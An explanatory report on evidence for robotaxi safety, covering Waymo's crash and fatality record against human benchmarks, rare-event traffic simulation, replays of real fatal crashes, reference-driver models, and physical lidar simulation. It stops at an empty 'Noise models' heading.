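Robotaxis often drive with nobody on board, so fewer people can get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those with an occupied car. Empty cars therefore explain part of the drop in injuries. They do not explain the drop in crashes with an airbag deployment, also 82 per cent, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the seat.

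A second complaint is about comparing fleets with the average human driver, whose record includes drunk driving and old cars. In a study covering 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92 per cent fewer than drivers overall. The comparison accounts for the age of the car but not for drunk or distracted driving.

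Waymo's crash figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers also leave out such vehicles. The figures do not cover obstruction either. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies rarely have to report such incidents to the federal government.

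### Deaths, and who was at fault

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it has too few miles to test one. News reports and crash filings describe at least three fatal crashes involving its robotaxis:

- On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, a car hit a Waymo from behind at high speed while it was stopped for a red light. The pile-up involved six cars and killed one person, according to a post on SegmentFault. Humanoid Liability, a website on legal liability, calls it the first death involving a truly driverless vehicle.
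- In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to let a pedestrian cross, according to the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A second vehicle then struck the fallen rider and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reports from Waymo's account.
- In August 2026 in Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

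The Dallas death came after the June data and in a city outside the comparison, but the other two fall within it. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over 271 million miles. An equally safe fleet would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 43 per cent of the time, so the record does not establish whether the fleet is safer or less safe than human drivers.

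That benchmark is a poor match because it counts people killed on all US roads, including freeways, while the Waymo figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison, with 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate Waymo's cars would have been in about 6 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent. This is encouraging but just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

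If neither death counts against Waymo, the distance falls just short of the failure-free requirement at the national rate and is about twice the 136 million miles required at the rate of 2.2. According to these accounts, another road user started the chain of events in each of the three crashes. But many of the 4,895 human drivers in the benchmark had also done nothing wrong, so excusing only Waymo's cars would bias the comparison. A fair comparison by fault would require judging the human crashes by the same standard, and the IIHS study judged only the automated ones. It found that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64.

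Another reason to count every crash is that a car can get hit because it braked oddly, yet not be legally at fault. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other cars ran into them 40 per cent less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference.

### What the miles could show, and when

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had, at today's human crash rates, over the distance the service had covered by several dates since then.

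| Date | Rider-only miles so far | Expected crashes with any injury | Expected serious or worse | Expected fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 0.074 million | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Early 2023 | 1 million | 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 27 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| End of 2024 | 50 million | 188 | 11 | 1.1 |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 1,023 | 58 | 6 |

When Waymo opened its driverless service, it could have learned almost nothing about safety from its driverless mileage. Its first million rider-only miles included only two police-reportable collisions (Waymo, 2023). By October 2023 the fleet had driven enough miles to compare injury rates. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 2.8. A comparison of serious injuries became possible during 2024,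 about four years after the service opened.

Companies can therefore drive enough miles to assess injury rates, but for serious injuries they can do so only after release. A new entrant would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars could cover that in about eight months, but tests before release normally have safety drivers on board, who would prevent some of the crashes the test is meant to count. For fatal crashes, the same fleet would need more than six years at the city-street rate. The entrant also cannot rely on Waymo's record, because Waymo uses different software and sensors.

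Software updates are less of an obstacle to a large fleet than the theory suggests. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so if every car ran the same new version, the fleet would cover 14 million miles in about three and a half weeks. Driving enough miles to assess fatal crashes would take about eight months. In both cases, the public would share the road with the new version while Waymo collected the evidence. Waymo's published rates also pool every version since 2020, so a fault introduced by a recent update would barely change them.

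The crash record is least useful for judging new places and weather. Waymo notes that none of the five cities has appreciable snow. Evidence on rain is also thin, because only 2 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads and nobody has published Waymo's mileage in the wet. A low average crash rate can also hide a weakness in one rare condition, such as the flooded roads that led to a recall of Waymo's cars. The comparison leaves out freeways too. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on them, citing an "imminent hazard", after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

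Waymo is expanding into a colder climate. In July 2026 it announced that driverless operation would soon begin in Denver. By late August, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) had reported that a human driver hit a Waymo there from behind. The company has no driverless miles in snow to draw on for its first winter in Denver, so its evidence has to come from supervised driving, test tracks and simulation.

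## Traffic simulation without sensors: rare crashes and replayed crashes

Waymo needed years and hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to build its crash record. A simulator can produce crashes much sooner, especially if it skips the sensor models and gives the driving software the true positions of all objects. Engineers use such simulators to estimate how often the software would crash in ordinary traffic and to find out whether it would have avoided real fatal crashes.

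### Making crashes more frequent without changing the answer

Nobody can verify that driving software always behaves correctly, because nobody can define correct behavior. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers others nearby. Instead of checking correctness, the paper estimates the probability that a measure of safety, such as the time left before a collision, falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

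For crashes, the calculation starts with x, which stands for everything the other road users do in one simulated run. Let P(x) be the probability of x in real traffic, and let c(x) be 1 if the software crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is

p = Σ P(x) × c(x)

Plain simulation draws each scenario x as often as it occurs in real traffic and estimates the crash probability p as the share of runs that end in a crash. As with road miles, the relative standard error after n runs is about 1/√(np). If p is one in a million, reducing this error to 10 per cent requires about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs.

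Importance sampling draws the traffic from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous manoeuvres are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

The engineer therefore samples from q and gives each crash a weight of P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose q makes every crash exactly 1,000 times as frequent. One run in a thousand now ends in a crash, so 100 crashes take only 100,000 runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.001, so the 100 crashes add up to 0.1. Dividing that by 100,000 runs gives the original rate of one in a million.

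The estimate is correct on average provided that q never gives zero probability to a crash that can happen in real traffic, but a single experiment can still be far off. Suppose half of the crash probability comes from cut-ins, which the sampler makes 2,000 times as frequent, and half from drivers running red lights, whose frequency it leaves unchanged. In 100,000 runs the engineer will see about 100 cut-in crashes and, 95 per cent of the time, no red-light crash. The estimate will then be half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, a single red-light crash with a weight of about 1 will push the estimate to roughly ten times the true value.

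### The curse of rarity

A good sampler has to make all the important kinds of crash more frequent, by similar factors. This is difficult in real traffic because a run involves so many choices. A run's weight is the product of one factor for every vehicle at every time step. If eight vehicles each choose an action ten times a second for ten seconds, there are 800 factors. Even if each factor differs from 1 by only 10 per cent, in a random direction, the product will typically be about 17 times too large or too small, and a few runs with huge weights will dominate the result. This is why most earlier methods worked only for short scenes with a few vehicles.

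A neural network could learn where to add danger, but it has to learn from crashes, which hardly ever occur. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. If only one example in a million contains anything relevant to safety, the other 999,999 add noise and no information, so more data of the same kind barely helps. Liu and Feng prove that, under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the irrelevant examples counted as zero.

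They add that the network needs to learn from near misses as well as crashes, because the difference between them shows which behaviour matters.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) built on this idea. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The "dense" version deletes every moment at which no crash was possible within the next second or so and joins the remaining moments. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the automated vehicle and received a reward whenever the automated vehicle crashed. The method deleted 99.3 per cent of time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data learned nothing.

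To estimate a crash rate, the network sets only the probability that one vehicle makes a dangerous move. At each moment, a formula picks the vehicle that could most easily cause a crash. All the others drive naturally, so their factors in the weight equal 1 and the product stays manageable. Training penalises each crash according to its weight, which pushes the network towards traffic in which no single crash counts for too much in the estimate.

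Feng and colleagues counted the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. The last two rows of the table report tests of a real car on a test track.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
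| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic raised the crash probability from 1.58 in ten million runs to 3.21 in a thousand, a factor of about 20,000. The test needed 91,000 runs, about ten times the 9,400 or so it would have needed with equal weights, but the speed-up was still very large.

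Feng and colleagues checked the method by running 234 million simulations in natural traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. The two sets of results agreed on crash types, impact speeds and near misses, within the precision of the test. With an alternative training method, in which the network learned from the traffic it was itself generating, crashes became steadily more frequent during training, yet the finished test underestimated the true crash rate. The red-light example shows how this can happen.

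For the track tests, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on empty roads while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. The tests needed only 117 runs, so at least a fifth of them must have ended in a virtual collision. The steering and braking were real, but the other vehicles came from the traffic model. The study varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but did not model weather.

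### An independent driving test

The same University of Michigan group has since turned the method into a proposed test that outside assessors could run without knowing how the software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, and a two-part revision followed in October 2026. The test combines an exam on 14 specified skills with a long drive through simulated traffic, which uses importance sampling.

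*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a newer version of Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 330 miles. The estimate comes from about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, which took 936 hours of computing. Human drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times per million miles, so the software's estimated crash rate is about 1,000 times as high.

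The drive also revealed faults that nobody had set out to test. In a small roundabout, another car edging in at a particular relative position made the software recalculate its path and get stuck. The developers fixed this after the group reported it. The software also kept going when it had right of way and another driver clearly was not going to stop. At a junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights. According to the 2025 paper, the crash rate leaves out laps in which the software got stuck, so it covers only some of these faults.

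In the skills exam, the software fails a skill if it collides in any run. It passed 6 of the 14 skills in both versions of the study, but not the same 6. In 2025 it failed on cars cutting in and passed unprotected left turns in all 53 test cases. In 2026 it passed cut-ins and failed the left turn, with collisions in 7 of 273 runs. The 2026 exam used a different rule to select test cases and had 91 for the left turn instead of 53. A pass therefore depends partly on which cases the assessor chooses. It also doesn't guarantee good driving. The software passed the cut-in test by braking much more cautiously than necessary in about four-fifths of runs.

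### Where the simulated crashes come from

In these studies, the estimated crash rate can be wrong even when the sampler is excellent, because the numerator of every weight contains the modeled value of the true probability P. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate for that kind of crash will be half what it should be, and the error bar will not include this bias.

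Dangerous behaviour is rare in traffic data. The Michigan group based its cut-in test on 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The hardest 1 per cent amounts to about 117 cut-ins, and a manoeuvre that occurs once in a million cut-ins will almost certainly be missing from the recordings. Standard models of how drivers follow other vehicles and change lanes do not help, because their designers built them for traffic without crashes.

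*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which every driver has a small chance, at each time step, of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the chances of the different errors until the mix of crash types matched police statistics. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, against 3.00 in reality. This agreement is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had tuned the error rates to crash statistics.

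The tuning also matches the frequency and types of crashes, but not necessarily their causes. Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes 41 per cent of crashes to failures to notice something and 33 per cent to bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap. The simulated drivers crash mostly because they fail to notice something. An automated vehicle may cope well with a driver who drifts over without looking and badly with one who speeds up to close a gap, even if both cause the same number of crashes between human drivers.

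The sampler has a similar bias. It estimates how dangerous a manoeuvre is from how a human driver would respond to it, and makes the dangerous ones more frequent. Situations where the software fails but people never would, such as when it stops for a car held at a red light, therefore occur no more often than in natural traffic.

None of this changes the result for Autoware, because an error of a factor of two or three is small next to a factor of 1,000. But for a vehicle whose crash rate is close to the human rate, the same error determines whether the vehicle is judged safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

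### Replaying fatal crashes

Engineers can replay real crashes instead of modelling dangerous drivers. They reconstruct a crash from police files, replace one of the drivers with the automated driving software and run the scene again. In *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo described doing this for every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 that its cars could have encountered. Waymo was already carrying passengers there.

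Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with 107 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed those with enough records, without knowing who the client was or what the work was for. The team then excluded crashes on roads that Waymo's cars did not use, and people the software could not replace, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists. This left 72 crashes involving 91 drivers. The team classed 52 of these drivers as "initiators", who made the first unexpected move, and 39 as "responders", who had to react to it.

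The researchers shifted the software's starting point so that the two cars would still meet if neither reacted, and then let the software drive normally. Without this shift, if the driver who died had been speeding, software that kept to the limit would reach the junction a second later, after the other car had gone. The researchers assumed that the other driver did nothing to avoid the crash, although real drivers often brake or swerve.

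The software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's place. Its design nearly guarantees this, since it cannot be drunk and is designed not to speed or run red lights. When it took the responder's place, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made 4 less severe. In the other 3, another car hit the software's car from behind, and the outcome was the same as in the real crash. Two of the three fatal crashes in Waymo's later road record, in San Francisco and Tempe, also began with another vehicle hitting its car from behind, so the replays correctly identified a kind of crash the software can do little about.

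The method can overstate the benefit because every scene is one that a human driver failed to survive or prevent. A second driver of the same ability would avoid some of the 39 crashes by luck. The replays also leave out crashes that people would normally avoid but the software might cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their results are not a full estimate of the effect on safety. Each scene also had only one reconstruction and one reported outcome, although police files often leave speeds and timings uncertain.

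### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Drivers who were drunk or who died in their crashes are an easy benchmark. A follow-up paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), compared the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is always sober and always looking in the right direction. The paper points out that no such person exists.

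NIEON's response time varies with the situation because the model assumes that a driver expects ordinary behaviour and gives up that expectation as contrary evidence builds up. This evidence takes longer to build up when a car ahead brakes gently than when a car shoots out of a side street, so the response comes later. Waymo used recordings of real crashes and near-crashes to fit a straight line relating response time to the time the evidence takes to build up. Once it responds, the modelled driver brakes with rapidly increasing deceleration, up to 8.3 metres per second squared, and may also swerve.

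Of the 39 scenes with the software as responder, 20 never became urgent, because the software was driving slowly or carefully enough, and three were the crashes from behind. In the remaining 16, the software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent, so less than half as much risk remained with the software as with NIEON.

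A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to show much on its own. It is more informative that NIEON avoided 30 of the 39 crashes overall, against the software's 32. That total includes the 20 scenes that never became urgent, because the model uses the software's driving up to the moment of danger. A sober, attentive human driver who kept to the speed limit would also have most of the software's advantage over the people who actually crashed.

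Waymo also uses the NIEON model as a pass mark. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the software has to compare well with NIEON on both collisions and injuries across a large set of simulated emergencies. Waymo can make the test stricter or more lenient by shifting the line for response time up or down, which has much the same effect as choosing a faster or slower group of human drivers.

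### The careful driver in UN rules

Regulators use reference drivers too. UN Regulation No. 157 requires systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways to avoid the crashes that a "competent and careful" human driver could prevent, and its guidance defines that driver with fixed numbers. When a car in the next lane has drifted 0.375 metres towards the system's lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 metres per second squared).

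If a system drives at 100 km/h and a car doing 70 km/h starts to cut in, the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. It shrinks by 9.6 metres before the modelled driver brakes, by 4.5 metres while braking builds up and by 2.4 metres before the speeds match. If the gap is more than about 16.5 metres when the car's drift becomes noticeable, the driver avoids the crash, and the system must too. If it is smaller, the rule treats the crash as unpreventable.

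With the same delay but NIEON's stronger and quicker braking, the limit would be about 14.9 metres. A crash that starts from a gap of 15.5 metres is therefore avoidable under only one of the two models of a good driver. Scanlon and colleagues also object to fixed delays because people react faster when a threat is more obvious. However, a fixed delay is easier for a regulator to check, since nobody has to decide when the evidence began to build up. In Waymo's method, people mark that moment by hand, following written rules.

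### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

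Waymo's statement gave the speeds but not the simulation behind them. The published braking figures for NIEON allow a rough check. A car travelling at 17 mph that brakes this way slows to 14 mph in about 0.3 seconds and to 6 mph in about 0.7 seconds. To hit at 6 mph instead of 14 mph, it has to start braking about 1.9 metres earlier, which takes a quarter of a second to cover at 17 mph, so the whole difference between the two impact speeds comes from an assumed quarter of a second. A computer could plausibly have that advantage over a person, but it is also about the difference between a quick and a slow human driver, so the result depends heavily on the response time Waymo sets as its benchmark.

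The comparison also starts with both drivers at 17 mph, and this assumption matters more. If the modelled human had been driving at 12 mph, with the same response time and the child appearing at the same distance, the car would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful person might well drive at that speed past a school at drop-off time, with children on the pavement and double-parked cars blocking the view. NIEON cannot assess the choice of speed, because it copies the software's speed up to the moment of danger. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given how close it was to the school and how many children were about. That question concerns the seconds before the child appeared, which a model of emergency braking does not cover.

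In the Chandler study the same feature worked against Waymo, because the modelled human benefited from the software's careful approach. It favours the company when a good human driver would have approached more slowly than the software did.

### Missed objects and bad weather

In the Michigan assessment, the software received the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It also received them when it drove a real car with working lidar, radar and cameras around the test track, because the researchers bypassed the perception software. Testing took place in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. Only one short track test relied on a car's own sensors, and in it a Tesla passed ten runs against a dummy car and a dummy child. Liu and colleagues name the realism of simulated sensors and of human behaviour as the two main gaps in their method.

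Waymo's replays are less idealised. They simulate the sensors' range, field of view and delays, and the 2022 study also mentions measurement noise. An object behind a building stays hidden until the car has a clear line of sight. But the road was dry in every Chandler crash for which the police recorded the road surface, so the replays provide no evidence about rain.

Importance sampling cannot make up for weather that the simulator leaves out. It can make a rare event more frequent only if the model gives that event some probability. A simulator that always reports a pedestrian's true position gives zero probability to the lidar missing a pedestrian in heavy rain. The resulting crash rate is unbiased only for a world in which perception never fails. Suppose the software crashes 0.5 times per million miles in that world. If real lidar failures cause 50 crashes per million miles driven in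 heavy rain, and 2 per cent of all miles are in heavy rain, they add 1 crash per million miles overall. The true rate is then 1.5 crashes per million miles, three times the simulated rate.

Engineers can add perception failures to a traffic simulation by corrupting the list of objects, for example by deleting a pedestrian for half a second. The same sampling methods would then work on missed pedestrians as well as cut-ins. To calculate the weights, engineers need to know how often a real lidar misses a pedestrian at a given distance in a given rainfall, and how long each miss lasts. Those probabilities have to come from sensor models or measurements, because traffic data does not include them.

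## Physical models of lidar in clear air

The traffic simulations described so far gave the driving software every pedestrian's true position. To estimate how often and for how long a real lidar would miss a pedestrian, engineers simulate the lidar pulse by pulse. Simple geometry shows where a pulse lands, but it is much harder to calculate whether enough light returns to be detected and what other light arrives with it.

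### One ray per pulse

A spinning lidar fires pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and repeats the pattern about ten times a second. For each pulse it computes the distance, d, from the time the light takes to return.

A simulator already holds a three-dimensional model of the scene, so it finds the distance by ray casting. It follows a straight line from the sensor in the direction of each pulse until the line meets a surface. If the pulse leaves at elevation angle θ and azimuth φ, the resulting point is

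(x, y, z) = d × (cos θ cos φ, cos θ sin φ, sin θ)

A lidar pulse angled 2 degrees downwards hits a surface 30 metres straight ahead at a point 1.05 metres below the sensor. If the lidar sits 1.9 metres above the road, that is about hip height on a pedestrian. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart sideways and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they land 10 and 21 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and an adult returns about 40 points. At 60 metres the same adult returns about 10.

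Ray tracing can run fast enough to keep up with the driving software. In the doctoral thesis *Virtual Sensorics*, Hanke (2020) modelled a four-layer lidar that measures in 1,560 directions per sweep. With three rays per direction, simulating a sweep took 25 milliseconds on average, within the 40 milliseconds allowed by the real sensor's update rate. Scene geometry can still cause errors. Driving simulators often draw a tree as a flat rectangle with a picture of a tree on it, transparent outside the outline. Unless the program checks the transparency wherever a ray hits, the simulated lidar detects the whole rectangle as a solid surface.

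### Returned power and the detection threshold

Plain ray casting produces a point for every ray that meets a surface. A real lidar needs enough returned light to tell the pulse from the background. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give the received power as

P_r = P_t × D² × η × σ / (4π × R⁴ × β²)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, D the diameter of the receiver's opening, η the fraction of light that survives losses in the air and the sensor, R the distance and β the angle by which the beam spreads. The target's cross-section, σ, measures how much light it sends back. For a matte surface that fills the whole beam, the lit area grows with the square of the distance, so σ = π × ρ × cos a × R² × β², where ρ is the surface's reflectivity and a is the angle at which the beam strikes it, measured from the perpendicular. Substituting this cancels β and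 two of the four powers of R:

P_r = P_t × D² × η × ρ × cos a / (4R²)

In clear air, every term except ρ, a and R is nearly constant for a given sensor, so a simulator can compare a relative power, ρ × cos a / R², with a detection threshold. In rain, η falls with distance.

If the detection threshold is a relative power of 0.00001, a surface that reflects 10 per cent of the light and faces the sensor can be detected up to 100 metres away, where its relative power is 0.1 / 100² = 0.00001. Halving the threshold extends the range to about 141 metres, because range grows with the square root of sensitivity. At the original threshold, turning the surface until the beam strikes it at 80 degrees from the perpendicular cuts the range to 42 metres.

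The inverse-square law holds only while the surface fills the beam. Once the beam is wider than the object in both directions, the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. If the surface with 10 per cent reflectance just fills the beam at 50 metres, the lidar can detect it only out to 71 metres instead of 100.

Some simulators use a simpler rule. *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* (2022) takes one figure from the sensor's data sheet, such as 10 per cent reflectivity at 100 metres, and increases the reflectivity needed for detection linearly with distance. A pedestrian in dark clothes that reflect 4 per cent is then detected only within 40 metres, whereas the inverse-square law gives 63 metres. Software tested with the linear rule could therefore fail because the simulated lidar detects the pedestrian later than a real one would.

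A sharp threshold is a simplification, because the returned energy varies randomly from pulse to pulse. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) analyses this variation for coherent lidars, which mix the returning light with light from their own laser. Light scattered from a rough surface interferes with itself, so the energy in a single measurement follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of detection is e^(−threshold / mean energy). In the example above, the chance is 78 per cent at 50 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and 14 per cent at 141 metres. Averaging several independent measurements makes the chance of detection fall more sharply with distance. A simulator with a sharp cut-off will show a pedestrian steadily at 95 metres when the real sensor would show scattered, flickering points.

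### Beams with a width

A lidar beam that spreads by 0.2 degrees is 35 centimetres wide at 100 metres, whereas a ray has no width. At the edge of an object, part of the light hits the object and the rest continues to whatever is behind it. If a quarter of the beam hits a pedestrian's shoulder, the shoulder returns a quarter of the power of a full hit, and the distance at which the lidar can detect it halves.

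The rest of the light may come back from a van 15 metres further on as a second echo. Some lidars report both echoes and others only one. If the two surfaces are close together, the echoes overlap and the lidar may report a single point between them. With a pulse 5 billionths of a second long, echoes overlap when the surfaces are less than about 75 centimetres apart. A simulation that leaves out beam width gives objects clean outlines, so it cannot test whether the perception software would merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them.

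Hanke's model casts extra rays around the central one, at the edges of the beam. If two rays hit surfaces at nearly the same distance, the model merges them into one point, and otherwise it reports two echoes. In a recorded drive with a real lidar, 79 per cent of points were first echoes, 20 per cent second and 1 per cent third, and the later echoes came mostly from guard rails. In a 2023 study by Manivasagam and colleagues, echoes after the first made up only about 5 per cent of the input on a Californian highway, but adding them to the simulated data brought the car's plan closer to the one it made from real data. The planned positions five seconds ahead were 2.71 metres apart, down from 3.22.

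More detailed models compute the full returned waveform, meaning the received power at every instant after the pulse. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes how simulators from aerial and satellite surveying cast many sub-rays inside the beam's cone and calculate the energy each one returns. A peak-finding program then turns the waveform into points, as the sensor's own electronics would. This reproduces weak, overlapping and distorted echoes in one calculation, but it requires many times more rays.

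Light can bounce off a glass wall, hit a person and return the same way, and the lidar then places a "ghost" of the person behind the glass. A ray caster that stops at the first surface never produces such ghosts. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) recorded real ones and ran a standard object detector on the data. With ordinary processing, the detector mistook 67.9 per cent of the ghost reflections for pedestrians, and a filter that used the full waveform cut this to 1.34 per cent. A car that brakes for a ghost can be hit from behind, so a simulation without ghosts makes the driving software look smoother and safer than it is.

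### Motion during the sweep

A sweep takes about a tenth of a second. At 30 metres per second, a car on a motorway moves 3 metres in that time. If the simulator freezes the scene at the end of the sweep, a car that the real lidar scanned at the start appears 3 metres from its position in the real data. Movement during the scan also stretches or compresses the car's outline in the real data.

The automated vehicle's own movement distorts the whole point cloud, but perception software usually corrects for this using the vehicle's measured motion. It cannot correct for the motion of other road users until it has detected them and estimated their speeds. In the 2023 study by Manivasagam and colleagues, leaving the vehicle's own motion out of the simulated sweep made little difference, but leaving out the motion of other vehicles lowered the agreement between detections on simulated and real data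 from 0.77 to 0.49, where 1 means identical. Most academic lidar simulators at the time ignored this effect. This hides errors in the position or speed of fast-moving vehicles, which matter most for software that has to judge whether a gap is big enough.

### Surfaces that return too little light, or too much

*LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that real lidars return about 10 per cent fewer points than ray casting predicts. Some vehicles lose far more points than others. Black paint absorbs most of the light, glossy paint and wet surfaces reflect part of a slanting beam away from the sensor, and most pulses pass through window glass. A simulator that gives every car the same matte surface therefore shows a black saloon at a distance where a real lidar gets only its number plate and a few points from the wheels, so the software seems to detect the car earlier than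 it really could.

Road signs, number plates and safety vests cause the opposite problem. They are retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source, and they can return thousands of times as much light as ordinary surfaces. Many new lidars have no moving parts and place a dense array of detectors behind a shared lens, much like a camera. Some of the light from a sign scatters inside the sensor and lands on detectors that point elsewhere. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this glare can create phantom objects and hide real ones. In its examples, a phantom wall under an overhead motorway sign makes a car brake, and a child beneath a stop sign disappears from the point cloud.

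A small fraction of the light returned by a sign can cause a false detection if it reaches the wrong detector. Suppose a sign 30 metres away returns as much light as a matte surface would if its reflectivity could be 300. Its relative power is 300 / 30² = 0.33, or 33,000 times the threshold from the earlier example. If one ten-thousandth of that light reaches another detector, the stray signal is still more than three times the threshold, and the detector reports a surface at 30 metres where there may be only air.

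Older lidars largely avoided glare. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the spinning sensor used to record several well-known driving datasets, has two groups of 32 detectors and activates only one detector in each group at a time. Gump and colleagues point out that datasets recorded with such sensors therefore show little glare. Checking a simulator against these datasets will not reveal that its lidar model leaves glare out.

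Very bright returns also distort measured distances. Many of the new sensors count single photons, and after each detection a detector needs several billionths of a second to reset. It therefore registers the earliest photons of a strong pulse and misses later ones, which makes the surface seem closer than it is. In *VisionSIM*, Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) simulate this reset time along with the pulse shape and glare. After they fitted their simulator to a commercial lidar, including these effects reduced the error in simulated depth by about 1.53 metres in a laboratory scene with a reflective sign. They have tested this on one device and a small set of scenes.

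### Sunlight and other lidars

Sunlight contains the same near-infrared light that lidars use, and its photons arrive at random times unrelated to the pulse. *Simulation-Driven Approach for Occlusion-Based Non-Line-Of-Sight Detection Using a Low-Cost Flash LiDAR* (2026) models them as a Poisson process spread evenly over the measuring window, with more photons from more reflective surfaces. The random variation in background light grows with the square root of the photon count, so four times as much light doubles it. The sensor then has to roughly double its threshold to keep the number of false detections the same, which reduces the range for the 10 per cent surface from 141 to 100 metres. In a simulator without sunlight, the lidar has the same range at noon as at midnight, so it detects pedestrians too early on bright days.

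Another vehicle's lidar can also send light into the receiver. If its pulse arrives 0.2 microseconds after the sensor fires, it looks like a surface 30 metres away. In *SSCATeR* (2025), a study of drone detection with lidar, interference between lidars accounted for 20 of one detector's 106 false detections and 33 of another's 332. Pulses arriving directly from another lidar created many more false points than reflected pulses but no more false detections, probably because the points were too bright to resemble a drone. A simulation of interference therefore needs realistic brightness as well as a realistic number of points. A simulation without interference cannot show its effects where many lidar-equipped vehicles gather, such as in a queue of robotaxis outside a station.

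### Noise models

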